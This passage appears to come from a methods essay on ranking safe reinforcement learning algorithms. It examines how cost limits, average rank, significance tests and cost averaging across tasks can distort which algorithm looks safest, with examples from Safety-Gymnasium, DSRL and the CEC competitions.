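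On one task, CPO and WCSAC (which constrains tail cost) both had a cost rate of 0.11 over all of training. In the last third of training, CPO scored 0.20 on the new measure and WCSAC 0.50, so WCSAC's unsafe steps came in much longer streaks. But the measure can't replace a cost limit. On three tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest scores late in training because it took the shortest route, straight through the forbidden region. Its final policies had costs of 9.00 to 9.39, although the limit was 5.

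### Changing the limit

Raising the limit from 25 to 30 moves Fast from third place to first among the four policies on the Goal-like task. Real rankings can be just as sensitive to the limit. On the middle difficulty level of CRAX, PPOPID, a version of PPO-Lagrangian that adjusts its penalty with a feedback controller, is safe on four of the eight tasks. Its costs on the other four are 25.2, 25.3, 26.1 and 26.5. With a limit of 27, PPOPID would be safe on all eight tasks, CRPO would be safe on seven instead of five, and PPO would still be safe on only one.

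This exercise applies a new limit to policies that have already been trained. PPOPID trained with a limit of 25, and if it had trained with 27, its costs would probably have ended up near 27. Changing the limit at evaluation therefore tests how easily the labels change. Comparing the algorithms under a different requirement would mean training them again.

Tomilin and colleagues retrained only PPO-Lagrangian when they tested three limits, so their test can't show whether the order of the algorithms would change. Return fell faster as the limit dropped below 25 than it rose as the limit increased above 25. This suggests that the choice of limit matters more among strict limits, where an algorithm poorly suited to them will lose a lot of return.

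Using one limit for all tasks is also a choice. Li and colleagues set higher limits for harder tasks, from 5 for the running robots to 40 for pressing buttons. They also tested two other methods that learn costs from people's comparisons, RLSF and PPO-BT. The next table shows which of the four methods the safety-first rule puts first under the limits they used, and which would come first if the same results faced a uniform limit of 25:

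| Task | Limit used | First, with return | First under a limit of 25, with return |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | PPO-Lagrangian, 2,619 | PPO-Lagrangian, 2,619 |
| Walker2d | 5 | PPO-Lagrangian, 3,057 | PPO-Lagrangian, 3,057 |
| Humanoid | 5 | PbCRL, 5,247 | PPO-BT, 5,948 |
| Goal | 20 | PbCRL, 23.41 | PPO-Lagrangian, 23.50 |
| Push | 35 | PbCRL, 3.20 | RLSF, 1.07 |
| Button | 40 | PPO-Lagrangian, 8.96 | RLSF, −2.01 |

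With a cost limit of 25, the winner changes on four of the six tasks. On Push and Button, RLSF would win because it is much more cautious than the others, even though its return on Button is negative. The comparison is unfair to methods that trained for a limit of 35 or 40 and used most of it. But a reader who needs a cost of at most 25 could conclude from these results that, of the four methods, only RLSF produces acceptable policies on those two tasks.

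An algorithm's training target can differ from the limit it has to meet. CDT, for example, takes a target cost as an input. Haroon and Fleming tested it on five tasks with a limit of 10. With a target of 10, it exceeded the limit on most of them. With a target of 2, it met the limit on all five, and its return fell by at most about 5%. On Goal and Button tasks with a limit of 25, CDT exceeded the limit even with a target of 5. An evaluator who always sets the target equal to the limit would treat these two cases alike, although lowering the target solves the problem only in the first.

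In the same experiment, CDT can count as safe or unsafe depending on which of two evaluations one reads. When a car-like robot drives in a circle with a target cost of 10, CDT's cost is 8.9 in one set of results, which is below the limit, and 11.1 in the other, which is above it.

DSRL tests each method under three cost limits, which are 10, 20 and 40 for the suite of tasks that CDT's adjustment fixed. This is a good test of whether an algorithm copes with both strict and loose requirements, but averaging the three normalized costs discards most of that information. Reporting a separate label for each limit would take three columns instead of one, but readers could then use the column for the limit closest to their own.

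## Average rank and its dependence on which algorithms are compared

Once every algorithm has a label on every task, the safety-first rule can order the algorithms on each task separately. A benchmark with 20 tasks then has 20 orders, which rarely agree. Average rank combines these orders by averaging each algorithm's place across the tasks. The main safe reinforcement learning benchmarks don't use it, but elsewhere in machine learning it is "perhaps the most commonly used criterion" for comparing many algorithms, according to *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (Painsky, 2025). Two competitions in constrained optimization have combined it with rules very similar to the safety-first rule, so they show how the combination works in practice.

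### From places to an average

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations*, give the usual definition, which splits the difference when algorithms tie:

> place on a task = 1 + (number of rivals that do better) + ½ × (number of rivals that tie)
>
> average rank = sum of places / number of tasks

In Ji and colleagues' results for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on three Goal tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian ranks first under the safety-first rule with the point robot and the car, and CPO ranks first with the four-legged robot. TRPO-Lagrangian's average rank is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or 1.33, and CPO's is 1.67.

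An algorithm's average rank is 1 plus the sum, over all its rivals, of the share of tasks on which each rival does better, with ties counting as half. For example, if three algorithms are compared and one of them loses to one rival on half the tasks and to the other on a quarter of them, with no ties, its average rank is 1.75. When only two algorithms are compared, average rank gives the same information as a count of wins, with ties again counting as half.

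The main reason for using ranks is that tasks have different scales, as Painsky (2026) notes in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, note that rank-based tests also don't assume normally distributed scores and are robust to outliers. Average rank also suits the safety-first rule, which produces an order but no meaningful score, because average rank needs only an order. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a huge one.

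Average rank is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method. With k algorithms, Borda gives k − 1 points for first place, k − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last. An algorithm's points on each task equal k minus its place, so the algorithm with the lowest average rank always has the highest average score. Borda points are equally spaced, so they don't fix the problem Painsky suggests using them to soften, which is that average rank treats the gap between first and fifth like the gap between 21st and 25th. Changing the order would require unequal steps between places.

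### The constrained optimization competitions

The IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC) held competitions in 2010 and 2017 with complete, published ranking rules. *Problem Definitions and Evaluation Criteria for the CEC 2010 Competition* (Mallipeddi and Suganthan, 2010) defined 18 functions to minimize under constraints. Each function had a 10-variable and a 30-variable version, making 36 problems. Each algorithm ran 25 times on each problem. A run was feasible if it found at least one feasible solution within its evaluation budget, and the feasibility rate was the share of feasible runs.

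Suganthan (2010), in *Comparison of Results on the 2010 CEC Benchmark Function Set*, sets out the order on each problem:

1. Algorithms with a feasibility rate of 100% come first, ordered by their mean objective value.
2. Algorithms with a rate between 0% and 100% come next, ordered by that rate.
3. Algorithms with a rate of 0% come last, ordered by their violation.

The organizers then added up each algorithm's 36 places and divided by 36. These are seven of the 12 entrants:

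| Final place | Algorithm | Sum of places | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | εDEg | 99 | 2.75 |
| 2 | ECHT | 148 | 4.11 |
| 3 | jDEsoco | 177 | 4.92 |
| 4 | DCDE | 179 | 4.97 |
| 5 | Co-CLPSO | 184 | 5.11 |
| 6 | IEMA | 195 | 5.42 |
| 8 | CDEb6e6rl | 256 | 7.11 |

The CEC rule extends the safety-first rule from single solutions to sets of 25 runs. In safe reinforcement learning, each run would be a seed, and the feasibility rate would be the share of seeds that produce a safe policy. An algorithm that was safe with every seed would rank above one that failed with a single seed, whatever their returns. Tetteh and Fleming's every-seed rule is equally strict about which algorithms pass, but the CEC rule also ranks those that fail.

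The 2017 competition had 28 problems, each with 10, 30, 50 and 100 variables. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Multiobjective Differential Evolution Enhanced with Principle Component Analysis for Constrained Optimization*, restate its rules, which order the algorithms twice on every problem. The order by means uses the feasibility rate first, then the mean violation, then the mean objective value. The order by medians looks only at each algorithm's median run and applies Deb's three clauses to it. The lowest total wins:

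> total = sum of 28 places by means + sum of 28 places by medians

Both orders depend more on how often an algorithm fails than on how badly. Suppose one algorithm is feasible in 13 of its 25 runs and violates the constraints by a huge amount in the other 12, while another is feasible in 12 runs and violates them only slightly in the other 13. The first ranks higher in both orders because it has the higher feasibility rate and a feasible median run. For a robot near people, it could easily be the wrong choice.

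Hellwig and Beyer also criticize the ranking because its two orders can cancel out. If three algorithms finish first, second and third by means, and third, second and first by medians, each has a total of 4 and all three tie. They report that this happens regularly with similar variants of an algorithm. They also criticize the competition for ignoring speed, and suggest a third order based on the places held after 10% and 50% of the budget, which would also help break such ties.

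They object, too, to adding places across problem sizes. A user knows in advance how many variables a problem has, so a total over all sizes hides information that the user could act on. Xu, He and Shang (2019), in *Helper and Equivalent Objectives*, applied the 2017 rules to 11 algorithms, and two of them show the effect:

| Variables | IUDE | MA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 198 | 271 |
| 30 | 261 | 261 |
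| 50 | 269 | 273 |
| 100 | 327 | 282 |
| Total | 1,055 | 1,087 |

IUDE has the better total almost entirely because of the smallest problems. Someone with a 100-variable problem should prefer MA-ES.

Hellwig and Beyer's most general criticism is that the final order depends on how many algorithms are compared. The rules fail independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the order of two algorithms not depend on which others are in the comparison. Hellwig and Beyer add that most intuitive ways of merging orders also fail this requirement.

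### Five tasks and a changing set of rivals

A small invented example shows how this happens. A and B are two algorithms on a benchmark of five tasks. On four tasks both are safe, B has the highest return and A the second highest. On the fifth, B exceeds the cost limit, every other algorithm is safe, and A has the highest return. With k algorithms in the comparison, B comes last on the fifth task, in place k:

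> average rank of A = (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1)/5 = 1.8
>
> average rank of B = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + k)/5 = (4 + k)/5

| Algorithms compared (k) | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | B |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | B |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | Tie |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | A |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | A |

Suppose the comparison starts with four algorithms, so B has the best average rank. The researchers then add two safe baselines that earn no return, a robot that stands still and a robot that turns on the spot. The baselines take the last two places on the first four tasks, so the ranks of A and B stay the same there. On the fifth task, both baselines finish ahead of B, which drops from fourth to sixth. A now has the best average rank, although neither algorithm has changed and B still beats A on four of the five tasks.

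Each of B's wins puts it one place ahead of A, while its violation puts it k − 1 places behind. The number of rivals therefore sets the penalty for a violation. With four algorithms, one violation cancels three wins, and with ten it cancels nine. Under average rank, adding a baseline makes a violation count for more, though researchers don't add baselines for that purpose.

The type of baseline matters as well. An added algorithm changes the gap between A and B only on tasks where it ranks between them. A baseline that exceeds the limit by more than B on the fifth task and has a low return on the others ranks below both A and B on every task, so adding it leaves the gap unchanged. By contrast, adding a safe baseline with a low return increases the rank penalty for violations.

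Adding an idle robot to a benchmark doesn't change the order of the other algorithms on any single task, but it can change which one has the best average rank. This complicates the case for including an idle robot in every benchmark. Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting the idle robot's results but leaving it out when they compute the ranks.

### How averaging loses the priority of safety

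With four algorithms, B ranks first even though it is unsafe on one task and A is safe on all five. The ranking on each task follows the safety-first rule, but the overall ranking does not, because B's four wins on return make up for its one violation. The rule's second premise forbids this kind of compensation.

More tasks make it easier for an unsafe algorithm to win. Suppose that six algorithms compete on 20 tasks, and B is unsafe and last on three of them. If B is first and A second on the other 17, and A is first on those three, then:

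> average rank of A = (17 × 2 + 3 × 1)/20 = 1.85
>
> average rank of B = (17 × 1 + 3 × 6)/20 = 1.75

Whether this is a defect depends on what the ranking is for. Average rank suits a researcher choosing an algorithm to develop further, who might reasonably prefer B because its three failures in 20 may be fixable. It is less suited to a company that plans to run one algorithm on 20 different robots. If the company chose B, three robots would break their limits, and good returns from the other 17 would not protect the people near those three.

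An evaluator who wants to put safety first across the whole benchmark can first compare the number of tasks on which each algorithm is unsafe, then use average rank to order algorithms with the same number. A then beats B for any k, whichever baselines are added. But this rule is very strict, because a cost of 25.1 on one of 38 tasks would put an algorithm below every rival that is safe on all of them. Whether a cost that close to the limit exceeds it often depends on which seeds the evaluator ran.

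### Reversals in published rankings

This dependence also appears in real results. In the 2010 competition, jDEsoco finished third with a rank sum of 177 and DCDE fourth with 179. Removing CDEb6e6rl, which finished eighth, swaps them. CDEb6e6rl did better than jDEsoco on 10 problems and better than DCDE on 13, so without it their rank sums fall to 167 and 166.

Xu and colleagues made three comparisons with the same eight outside algorithms, changing only the versions of their own algorithm, HECO-DE. IUDE and MA-ES swap places twice:

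| HECO-DE versions in the comparison | IUDE | MA-ES | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full algorithm and two altered versions | 1,055 | 1,087 | IUDE |
| Five values of the setting λ | 1,362 | 1,335 | MA-ES |
| Five values of the setting γ | 1,300 | 1,332 | IUDE |

The paper's own conclusion still holds, because every version of HECO-DE has a lower total than every outside algorithm in all three comparisons. But whether IUDE or MA-ES ranks better depends on which of HECO-DE's settings the researchers were varying.

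Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues produced such reversals deliberately, using the published accuracies of time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. They made weakened variants of two leading classifiers, TS-CHIEF and DrCIF, by blending their accuracies with those of a weaker method. When they replaced the weakened TS-CHIEF with the weakened DrCIF, the original DrCIF moved ahead of the original TS-CHIEF. In a test with only real algorithms, replacing one weaker classifier with another moved DrCIF ahead of InceptionTime.

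Adding weaker variants of an algorithm to a comparison improves its average rank relative to its rivals', because the variants usually finish just below it and push down the rivals it beats. Benavoli and colleagues describe this pattern. Suppose that a new algorithm loses to an established one on six tasks out of ten, and its developers include three weakened versions of it. On those six tasks, the established algorithm ranks first and the new one second. On the other four, the new algorithm ranks first and its three variants also beat the established one, which ranks fifth. The new algorithm's average rank is (6 × 2 + 4 × 1)/10, or 1.6, and the established one's is (6 × 1 + 4 × 5)/10, or 2.6, so the new algorithm ranks better overall despite losing on most tasks.

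This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers test weakened versions of a method to find out which parts matter, and it is natural to put those versions in the main table. The remedy is again to report them but leave them out when computing ranks.

### Significance tests built on average rank

Differences in average rank may be due to chance, and researchers commonly check this with the Friedman test. It asks how likely the observed ranks would be if all the algorithms were equally good. In that case, each of k algorithms would expect a sum of places of n(k + 1)/2 over n tasks. The test measures how far the actual sums stray from that:

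> F = 12/(n k (k + 1)) × sum over algorithms of (sum of places − n(k + 1)/2)²

If F is too large for chance, at least some of the algorithms differ, but the test doesn't identify them. A follow-up test compares them in pairs and declares two algorithms different if:

> difference in average rank ≥ z × √(k(k + 1)/(6n))

The value of z depends on how many pairs of algorithms are compared, since more comparisons mean more chances of a false alarm. The 12 algorithms in the 2010 competition make 66 pairs, and a simple correction for that number makes z about 3.37. Over the competition's 36 problems, two algorithms' average ranks must then differ by about 2.86 for the test to distinguish them. The winner, εDEg, is only 2.67 ahead of IEMA in sixth, so the test can't distinguish the two.

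That seems far too cautious, because εDEg did better than IEMA on 28 problems, worse on seven and the same on one. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 times, which is significant even after correcting for 66 pairwise comparisons. Both calculations overstate the evidence somewhat, because they treat the 36 problems as independent when they are 18 functions in two sizes. Painsky also notes that the Friedman test can detect a difference among algorithms when the follow-up test can't identify which ones differ.

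The follow-up test can also err in the other direction. Benavoli and colleagues give an example with 20 datasets, retold here with different letters and with 1 as the best place:

| Algorithm | Accuracy on datasets 1–10 | Accuracy on datasets 11–20 | Places | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 80 | 5 and 3 | 4.0 |
| Q | 80 | 50 | 1 and 4 | 2.5 |
| X | 55 | 45 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
| Y | 60 | 85 | 3 and 2 | 2.5 |
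| Z | 65 | 90 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 |

P and Q each beat the other on ten datasets, always by 30 points, and a test of the two alone gives no evidence of a difference. When X, Y and Z are included, the average ranks of P and Q differ by 1.5, which exceeds the significance threshold of about 1.4. This happens because X, Y and Z all finish between P and Q on the datasets where Q wins, but none of them does on the datasets where P wins.

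In a second example, Q really is better than P, and the comparison also includes three much stronger algorithms. Benavoli and colleagues repeatedly simulated 20 datasets. A test of P and Q alone detected the difference 94% of the time, while the test based on average ranks detected it less than 5% of the time. The strong algorithms didn't affect the gap between P and Q, but the larger k raised the threshold.

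They found the same instability with seven real classifiers on 54 datasets. The difference between hidden naive Bayes and ordinary naive Bayes was significant in seven of the ten possible comparisons that included two of the other five classifiers, and in nine of the ten that included three.

### Comparing algorithms two at a time

Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing two algorithms with a test that uses only those two algorithms' results. The sign test counts the tasks each one wins. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also accounts for the size of the wins. It ranks the differences by absolute size, then compares the sum of the ranks for one algorithm's wins with the sum for the other's. It is more powerful than the sign test if the differences are roughly symmetric.

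Only the sign test works directly with the safety-first rule. The Wilcoxon test requires the size of each difference between A and B, which the rule doesn't define when one policy is safe and the other isn't. The sign test is weak, however. B's 4–1 record against A has a p-value of 0.375, which is no evidence of a difference, and even 5–0 would give 0.0625. With this test, a benchmark needs at least six tasks before any result can be significant at the usual 5% level.

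Even these tests depend partly on which other algorithms are compared. The p-value for a pair stays the same, but the correction for multiple comparisons changes. When Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues swapped the weakened variants, the difference between TS-CHIEF and DrCIF went from not significant to significant under a corrected Wilcoxon test. They therefore propose a matrix that reports every pair separately, puts descriptive figures ahead of significance tests, and orders the algorithms by a measure that doesn't depend on which others are included.

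A matrix of pairs may not contain an overall order at all. The 2010 competition provides a real example among the algorithms that finished third, fourth and sixth:

| Pair | Problems won | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| DCDE against jDEsoco | 19–17 | 0 |
| jDEsoco against IEMA | 18–17 | 1 |
| IEMA against DCDE | 19–17 | 0 |

DCDE beats jDEsoco, jDEsoco beats IEMA, and IEMA beats DCDE, so none of the three is best. Average rank can never produce a cycle like this, because it gives each algorithm a single number. The margins are so small that it is sensible to treat the three as tied, but a competition that has to award third place can't do that.

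The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, no method of merging voters' orders can meet four conditions at once: it always produces a complete order, it ranks one alternative above another whenever every voter does, it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it has no dictator. Here the voters are tasks, and a dictator would be one task that settled every comparison. Average rank violates independence, and pairwise comparison does not always produce a complete order. The theorem does not apply to averaged scores, because they use more information than the orders, but the safety-first rule gives only an order on each task, so there are no scores to average.

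Algorithms can also be ranked by how often they come first. Painsky argues that people usually want to know which algorithm is most likely to win on a new dataset, and the standard estimate is the share of datasets that it has won. B's share is 80% and A's is 20%, however many weak baselines are included. The share of wins still depends on which algorithms are compared, because adding a close variant of B that narrowly beat it on three tasks would leave B with one win, the same as A. Counting wins also treats B's violation on the fifth task the same as a safe second place, which is a serious drawback for a safety benchmark.

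Painsky gives some weight to lower places as well as to first place. One version uses only first and second places and chooses the weights to limit the worst possible error. With n tasks, the weight on first places is then 1 − 1/(2n + 2), or 11/12 for five tasks, which gives B about 73% and A 25%. Another version fits the weights to the data. To address whether the leader is really the best, Painsky proposes naming a small set of algorithms that very probably includes the best one. If B won 40 of 50 tasks and A won the other ten, the set given by the large-sample formula would contain only B at 95% confidence. If B won four of five tasks and A won the other, it would contain both, although five tasks are too few for the formula to be reliable.

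Average rank is still defensible. It is easy to compute and explain, it always produces an order, and if one algorithm beats another on every task, no choice of rivals can reverse them. It also got the most important result in the 2010 competition right by the pairwise standard, since εDEg beat each of its 11 rivals head to head. The two entrants that swapped places were separated by two places out of nearly 180, a gap too small to rely on. The A and B example is more worrying because a 4–1 record is not a near-tie, and because a careful safety researcher would add safe, weak baselines.

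A benchmark could fix a panel of algorithms in advance and rank each new algorithm against that panel alone. Other submissions would then not affect the order of two new algorithms. But the panel has to include strong algorithms. If its members were all safe but weak, A would come first on all five tasks and B on only four. A would therefore always have the better average rank, and B's four wins over A would not affect their order.

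A precaution that takes less compute is to recompute the ranking with each algorithm removed in turn and report any pair that changes order. This needs no new training runs, and it would have shown that the third place in 2010 was fragile.

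## Averaging over tasks that differ in kind and difficulty

An average over tasks can mislead even when the set of algorithms is fixed. Averaging ranks treats a first place for the highest return on one task the same as a first place for the smallest violation on another. A benchmark with many similar tasks favours whichever algorithm suits them. Safe reinforcement learning papers more often average costs than ranks, and a very low cost on one task can then hide a violation on another.

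### What a place measures

Under the safety-first rule, an algorithm's rank on a task can reflect its return, its constraint violation, or whether it is labeled safe, depending on how many of the algorithms are safe on that task.

Ji and colleagues tested PPO and eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium, and their results include all three situations. All eight were safe when the ant robot pushed a box, two were safe when a car pressed buttons, and none was safe when a model racing car pressed them. The table gives the normalized return and normalized cost of four algorithms, then their ranks among the eight. RCPO adjusts a penalty on cost during training, as TRPO-Lagrangian does, and CUP is related to FOCOPS.

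| Algorithm | Ant, box | Car, buttons | Racing car, buttons | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | 0.33 / 0.00, 1st | −0.19 / 1.73, 5th | −0.07 / 1.19, 1st | 2.33 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.30 / 0.00, 2nd | −0.04 / 1.08, 3rd | −0.02 / 1.77, 2nd | 2.33 |
| CUP | 0.20 / 0.00, 3rd | 0.04 / 5.50, 8th | 0.00 / 5.23, 8th | 6.33 |
| FOCOPS | −0.30 / 0.03, 8th | 0.04 / 1.21, 4th | −0.10 / 3.37, 7th | 6.33 |

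CUP and FOCOPS have the same average rank, 6.33, for different reasons. CUP did fairly well with the box, but its cost was more than five times the limit on both button tasks. FOCOPS earned a negative return with the box but exceeded the limit by much less. The average ranks alone don't show which of the two was more dangerous. RCPO also ranked first on two tasks for different reasons. With the box, it had the highest return of the eight safe algorithms. With the racing car, it exceeded the limit by less than the other seven, but its return was negative.

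Average rank adds up pairwise comparisons, so we can count how many each criterion settles. Eight algorithms form 28 pairs on each task. Ji and colleagues' main table covers 20 navigation tasks, in which robots reach goals, press buttons, push boxes or drive in circles, and six velocity tasks, in which they run forward under a speed limit. The next table gives the share of pairs that each criterion settles, with ties on return in the first column.

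| Tasks | Return | Safe label | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 navigation tasks | 26% | 40% | 34% |
| 6 velocity tasks | 84% | 15% | 1% |

Average rank is close to a ranking by return on the velocity tasks, but return decides only about a quarter of the comparisons on the navigation tasks. An average over all 26 tasks mixes safety and return in proportions that nobody chose, and those proportions would change if the algorithms became safer.

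Average rank can fairly be defended as a measure of how often the safety-first rule prefers an algorithm to its rivals. It is like an election count, which means something even though voters rank candidates for different reasons. But most readers want to know what an algorithm is good at, and for that the evaluator has to report how many of its wins came from each criterion.

### The size of a win

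Converting returns to places also discards the size of the differences. On the velocity task with the ant robot, all eight safe algorithms stayed within the limit. CUP came first with a return of 3,297 and FOCOPS second with 3,291, a difference of 0.2%. Seventh place had 3,071 and eighth had 2,276. The drop of one place from seventh to eighth is therefore a loss of 794 points, compared with only 227 over the six places from first to seventh.

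Ranks also omit the size of a safety violation. TRPO-Lagrangian ranked last of the eight algorithms on two velocity tasks because it was the only one to exceed the cost limit of 25. Its cost was 25.23 with the cheetah-like robot, where it had the third-highest return, and 59.85 with the humanoid. The second excess is about 150 times the first, but both led to the same rank.

Small differences are especially common on tasks that are too hard for every method. Li and colleagues retrained four methods with a uniform cost limit of 20 instead of the usual limits. Returns on Push and Button fell to near zero for all four, and Li and colleagues call the methods indistinguishable there. The safety-first rule still ranks them. On Push, PPO-Lagrangian comes first with a return of 1.81 and a cost of 19.82. PbCRL has almost the same results, 1.77 and 20.66, but comes third, behind a method with a return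 of 0.73. This order counts as much in an average rank as one from a task with clear differences.

Averaging the returns would preserve their sizes, but a single task could then dominate the average. Over the 20 navigation tasks, RCPO averages a normalized return of 0.78 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.64. A third of RCPO's total comes from its inflated score of 5.30 on one box-pushing task. Without that task, RCPO averages 0.55 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.63.

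*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), another safe reinforcement learning benchmark, limits this problem by capping normalized return at 1, but an algorithm then gets no credit for beating the reference. Applying the same cap to all 20 tasks gives RCPO an average of 0.50 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.55. Average rank also limits the influence of any one task, because an algorithm's rank on a task can change by at most the number of its rivals.

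### How many tasks of each kind

Safety-Gymnasium has 46 tasks for single robots, 40 for navigation and six for velocity. The navigation tasks combine five robots, four jobs and two levels of difficulty, whereas the velocity tasks all use one job at one level. Adding another navigation robot would create eight more tasks. An average over all 46 tasks gives navigation nearly seven times as much weight as keeping to a speed limit, without anyone having to decide that it matters that much more.

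Suppose that algorithm X ranks first on every navigation task and third on every velocity task, while Y ranks second on navigation and first on velocity. Their average ranks are:

> all 46 tasks equal: X = (40 × 1 + 6 × 3)/46 = 1.26, Y = (40 × 2 + 6 × 1)/46 = 1.87
>
> both families equal: X = (1 + 3)/2 = 2.0, Y = (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5

X leads whenever navigation gets more than two-thirds of the weight. Giving each family equal weight isn't neutral either, because someone has to decide what counts as a family. If reaching goals, pressing buttons, pushing boxes, driving in circles and running are five families, four of them are navigation, so navigation gets 80% of the weight and X leads again, 1.4 to 1.8.

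Ji and colleagues' results contain a real example. Their main table includes only the easier navigation level, so it has 20 navigation tasks and six velocity tasks and is less lopsided than the full benchmark. These are the average ranks of four of the eight safe algorithms under the safety-first rule. CPPO-PID uses a feedback controller to adjust its penalty on cost.

| Algorithm | Navigation | Velocity | All 26 tasks equal | Families equal |
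|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3.50 | 4.83 | 3.81 | 4.17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.68 | 4.33 | 3.83 | 4.00 |
| CUP | 4.55 | 3.50 | 4.31 | 4.03 |
| CPPO-PID | 4.88 | 3.25 | 4.50 | 4.06 |

TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian are nearly tied for first when every task counts equally, but TRPO-Lagrangian drops to fourth, behind CUP and CPPO-PID, when every task family counts equally. The differences in the last column are small, and with six velocity tasks they could easily be due to chance. The columns for the separate families are more useful, because someone who wants to drive a robot around obstacles can ignore the velocity results.

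The best algorithm also varies by task in other benchmarks. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues report that FOCOPS does best on navigation and on reaching with a robot arm, and worst on tasks where a robot has to move forward. Zhao and colleagues compared Lagrangian methods with hierarchical methods, which correct each action in a separate safety layer. With arm robots, the Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward, while the hierarchical ones did well on both reward and safety. With legged robots, the Lagrangian methods were the safest and the hierarchical ones had trouble, particularly with the ant. Zhao and colleagues' final summary can't show this pattern because it averages each algorithm's results over all the robots.

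Some hard tasks mainly reward caution, such as the hardest Goal task under Wagner and colleagues' limit of zero. Including more of these tasks in a benchmark gives them more weight in the average, so cautious algorithms will rank higher under the safety-first rule, even if they earn almost no return.

Other hard tasks are more informative than easy ones. Zhao and colleagues replaced eight fixed hazards with eight "ghosts" that drift towards the robot. Most of the safe algorithms kept roughly the same return relative to TRPO, and the gap in cost between TRPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-IPO widened. It therefore makes little sense to give all harder tasks more weight, or all of them less, because their usefulness depends on whether any algorithm can still do them. Algorithms could still do the task with ghosts, but could barely do Push under Li and colleagues' limit of 20. Tomilin and colleagues avoid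 choosing a single weight by also reporting wins and the share of safe tasks separately for each difficulty level.

Near-duplicate tasks inflate an average less visibly. Nine of the 38 tasks that Liu and colleagues assembled for DSRL come from the driving simulator MetaDrive. They use the same kind of vehicle and combine three levels of road difficulty with three densities of traffic. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares ten offline methods on 34 of the DSRL tasks. On all nine MetaDrive tasks, CPQ has a normalized return between −0.08 and −0.04, and the paper's own method, RCDT, has the highest safe return, with one tie.

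These nine results look much more like one finding repeated than nine separate findings, yet they account for over a quarter of the 34 tasks. Averaging the nine places and counting the average once would avoid giving one finding the weight of nine. But it would also hide any real differences between light and heavy traffic, so the evaluator should check for those before merging the tasks.

### Low costs that offset violations

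Averaging costs can also hide violations. Suppose an algorithm has a normalized cost of 0.2 on one task and 1.6 on another, where the limit is 1. The average is 0.9, which looks safe although the algorithm exceeded the second limit by 60%. Averaging the violations instead, as Safety Gym does with its own scaling, gives (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3, which still shows that the algorithm exceeded a limit.

The difference comes from the unused part of the limit, or slack. A cost of 0.2 leaves a slack of 0.8, and a cost above 1 leaves none. For any set of tasks:

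> average normalized cost = 1 + average violation − average slack

In the example, this is 1 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.9. The average falls below 1 whenever the slack exceeds the violations. Averaging therefore lets extra safety on some tasks offset violations on others. This conflicts with the reasoning behind the safety-first rule, under which extra safety below the limit has no value.

Many DSRL scores are already averages over three cost limits, which are meant to test how well a method adapts. In the comparison that includes RCDT, the limits for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks are 20, 40 and 80. A policy that ignores the limit has the same cost C each time, so its score is:

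> (C/20 + C/40 + C/80)/3 = C/34.3

A policy that doesn't adapt to the cost limit counts as safe up to a cost of about 34, which is over 70% above the strictest limit. BC-All, which imitates every recording whether safe or not, is probably such a policy. Its score of 0.95 on the easier Goal task with the Point robot corresponds to a cost of about 33, and the table marks it as safe. A test designed to reward adaptation can therefore pass a policy that doesn't adapt. Keswani and colleagues avoid this by using one limit for each group of tasks, 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the rest.

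### Suite averages in a comparison of offline methods

RCDT extends CDT by adding a penalty on cost, giving more weight to recordings with high return and low cost, and using estimates of future reward to guide training. The paper averages its results over three suites of tasks, one for each simulator. The next table gives the average normalized costs of five methods, and its last two columns come from the paper's results on individual tasks. TraC labels recordings as desirable or undesirable and learns to imitate the desirable ones. FISOR tries to identify the largest region in which a policy can stay safe.

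| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (17 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Average violation, all 34 | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 11 |
| RCDT | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 5 |
| TraC | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 4 |
| BC-Safe | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 6 |
| FISOR | 3.81 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.69 | 6 |

On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CDT's average cost of 1.09 is above the limit, as the paper points out, while RCDT's 0.95 is below it. The paper also notes that RCDT lowers cost in all three suites. RCDT is the safer of the two, since it breaks the limit on fewer than half as many tasks as CDT.

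RCDT's average cost is 0.95, but it exceeds the limit on four of the 17 tasks, with costs from 1.62 to 2.46. It averages 1.24 on the 12 navigation tasks and 0.24 on the five velocity tasks, which bring the overall average below 1. Staying well under the limit on one task doesn't make a violation on another less harmful, so the overall average doesn't show that RCDT is safe on this suite.

CDT nearly passed in the same way. Its cost was 3.45 on the harder task in which a car drives in circles. If that cost had been 1.90, still almost twice the limit, CDT's suite average would have been 1.00.

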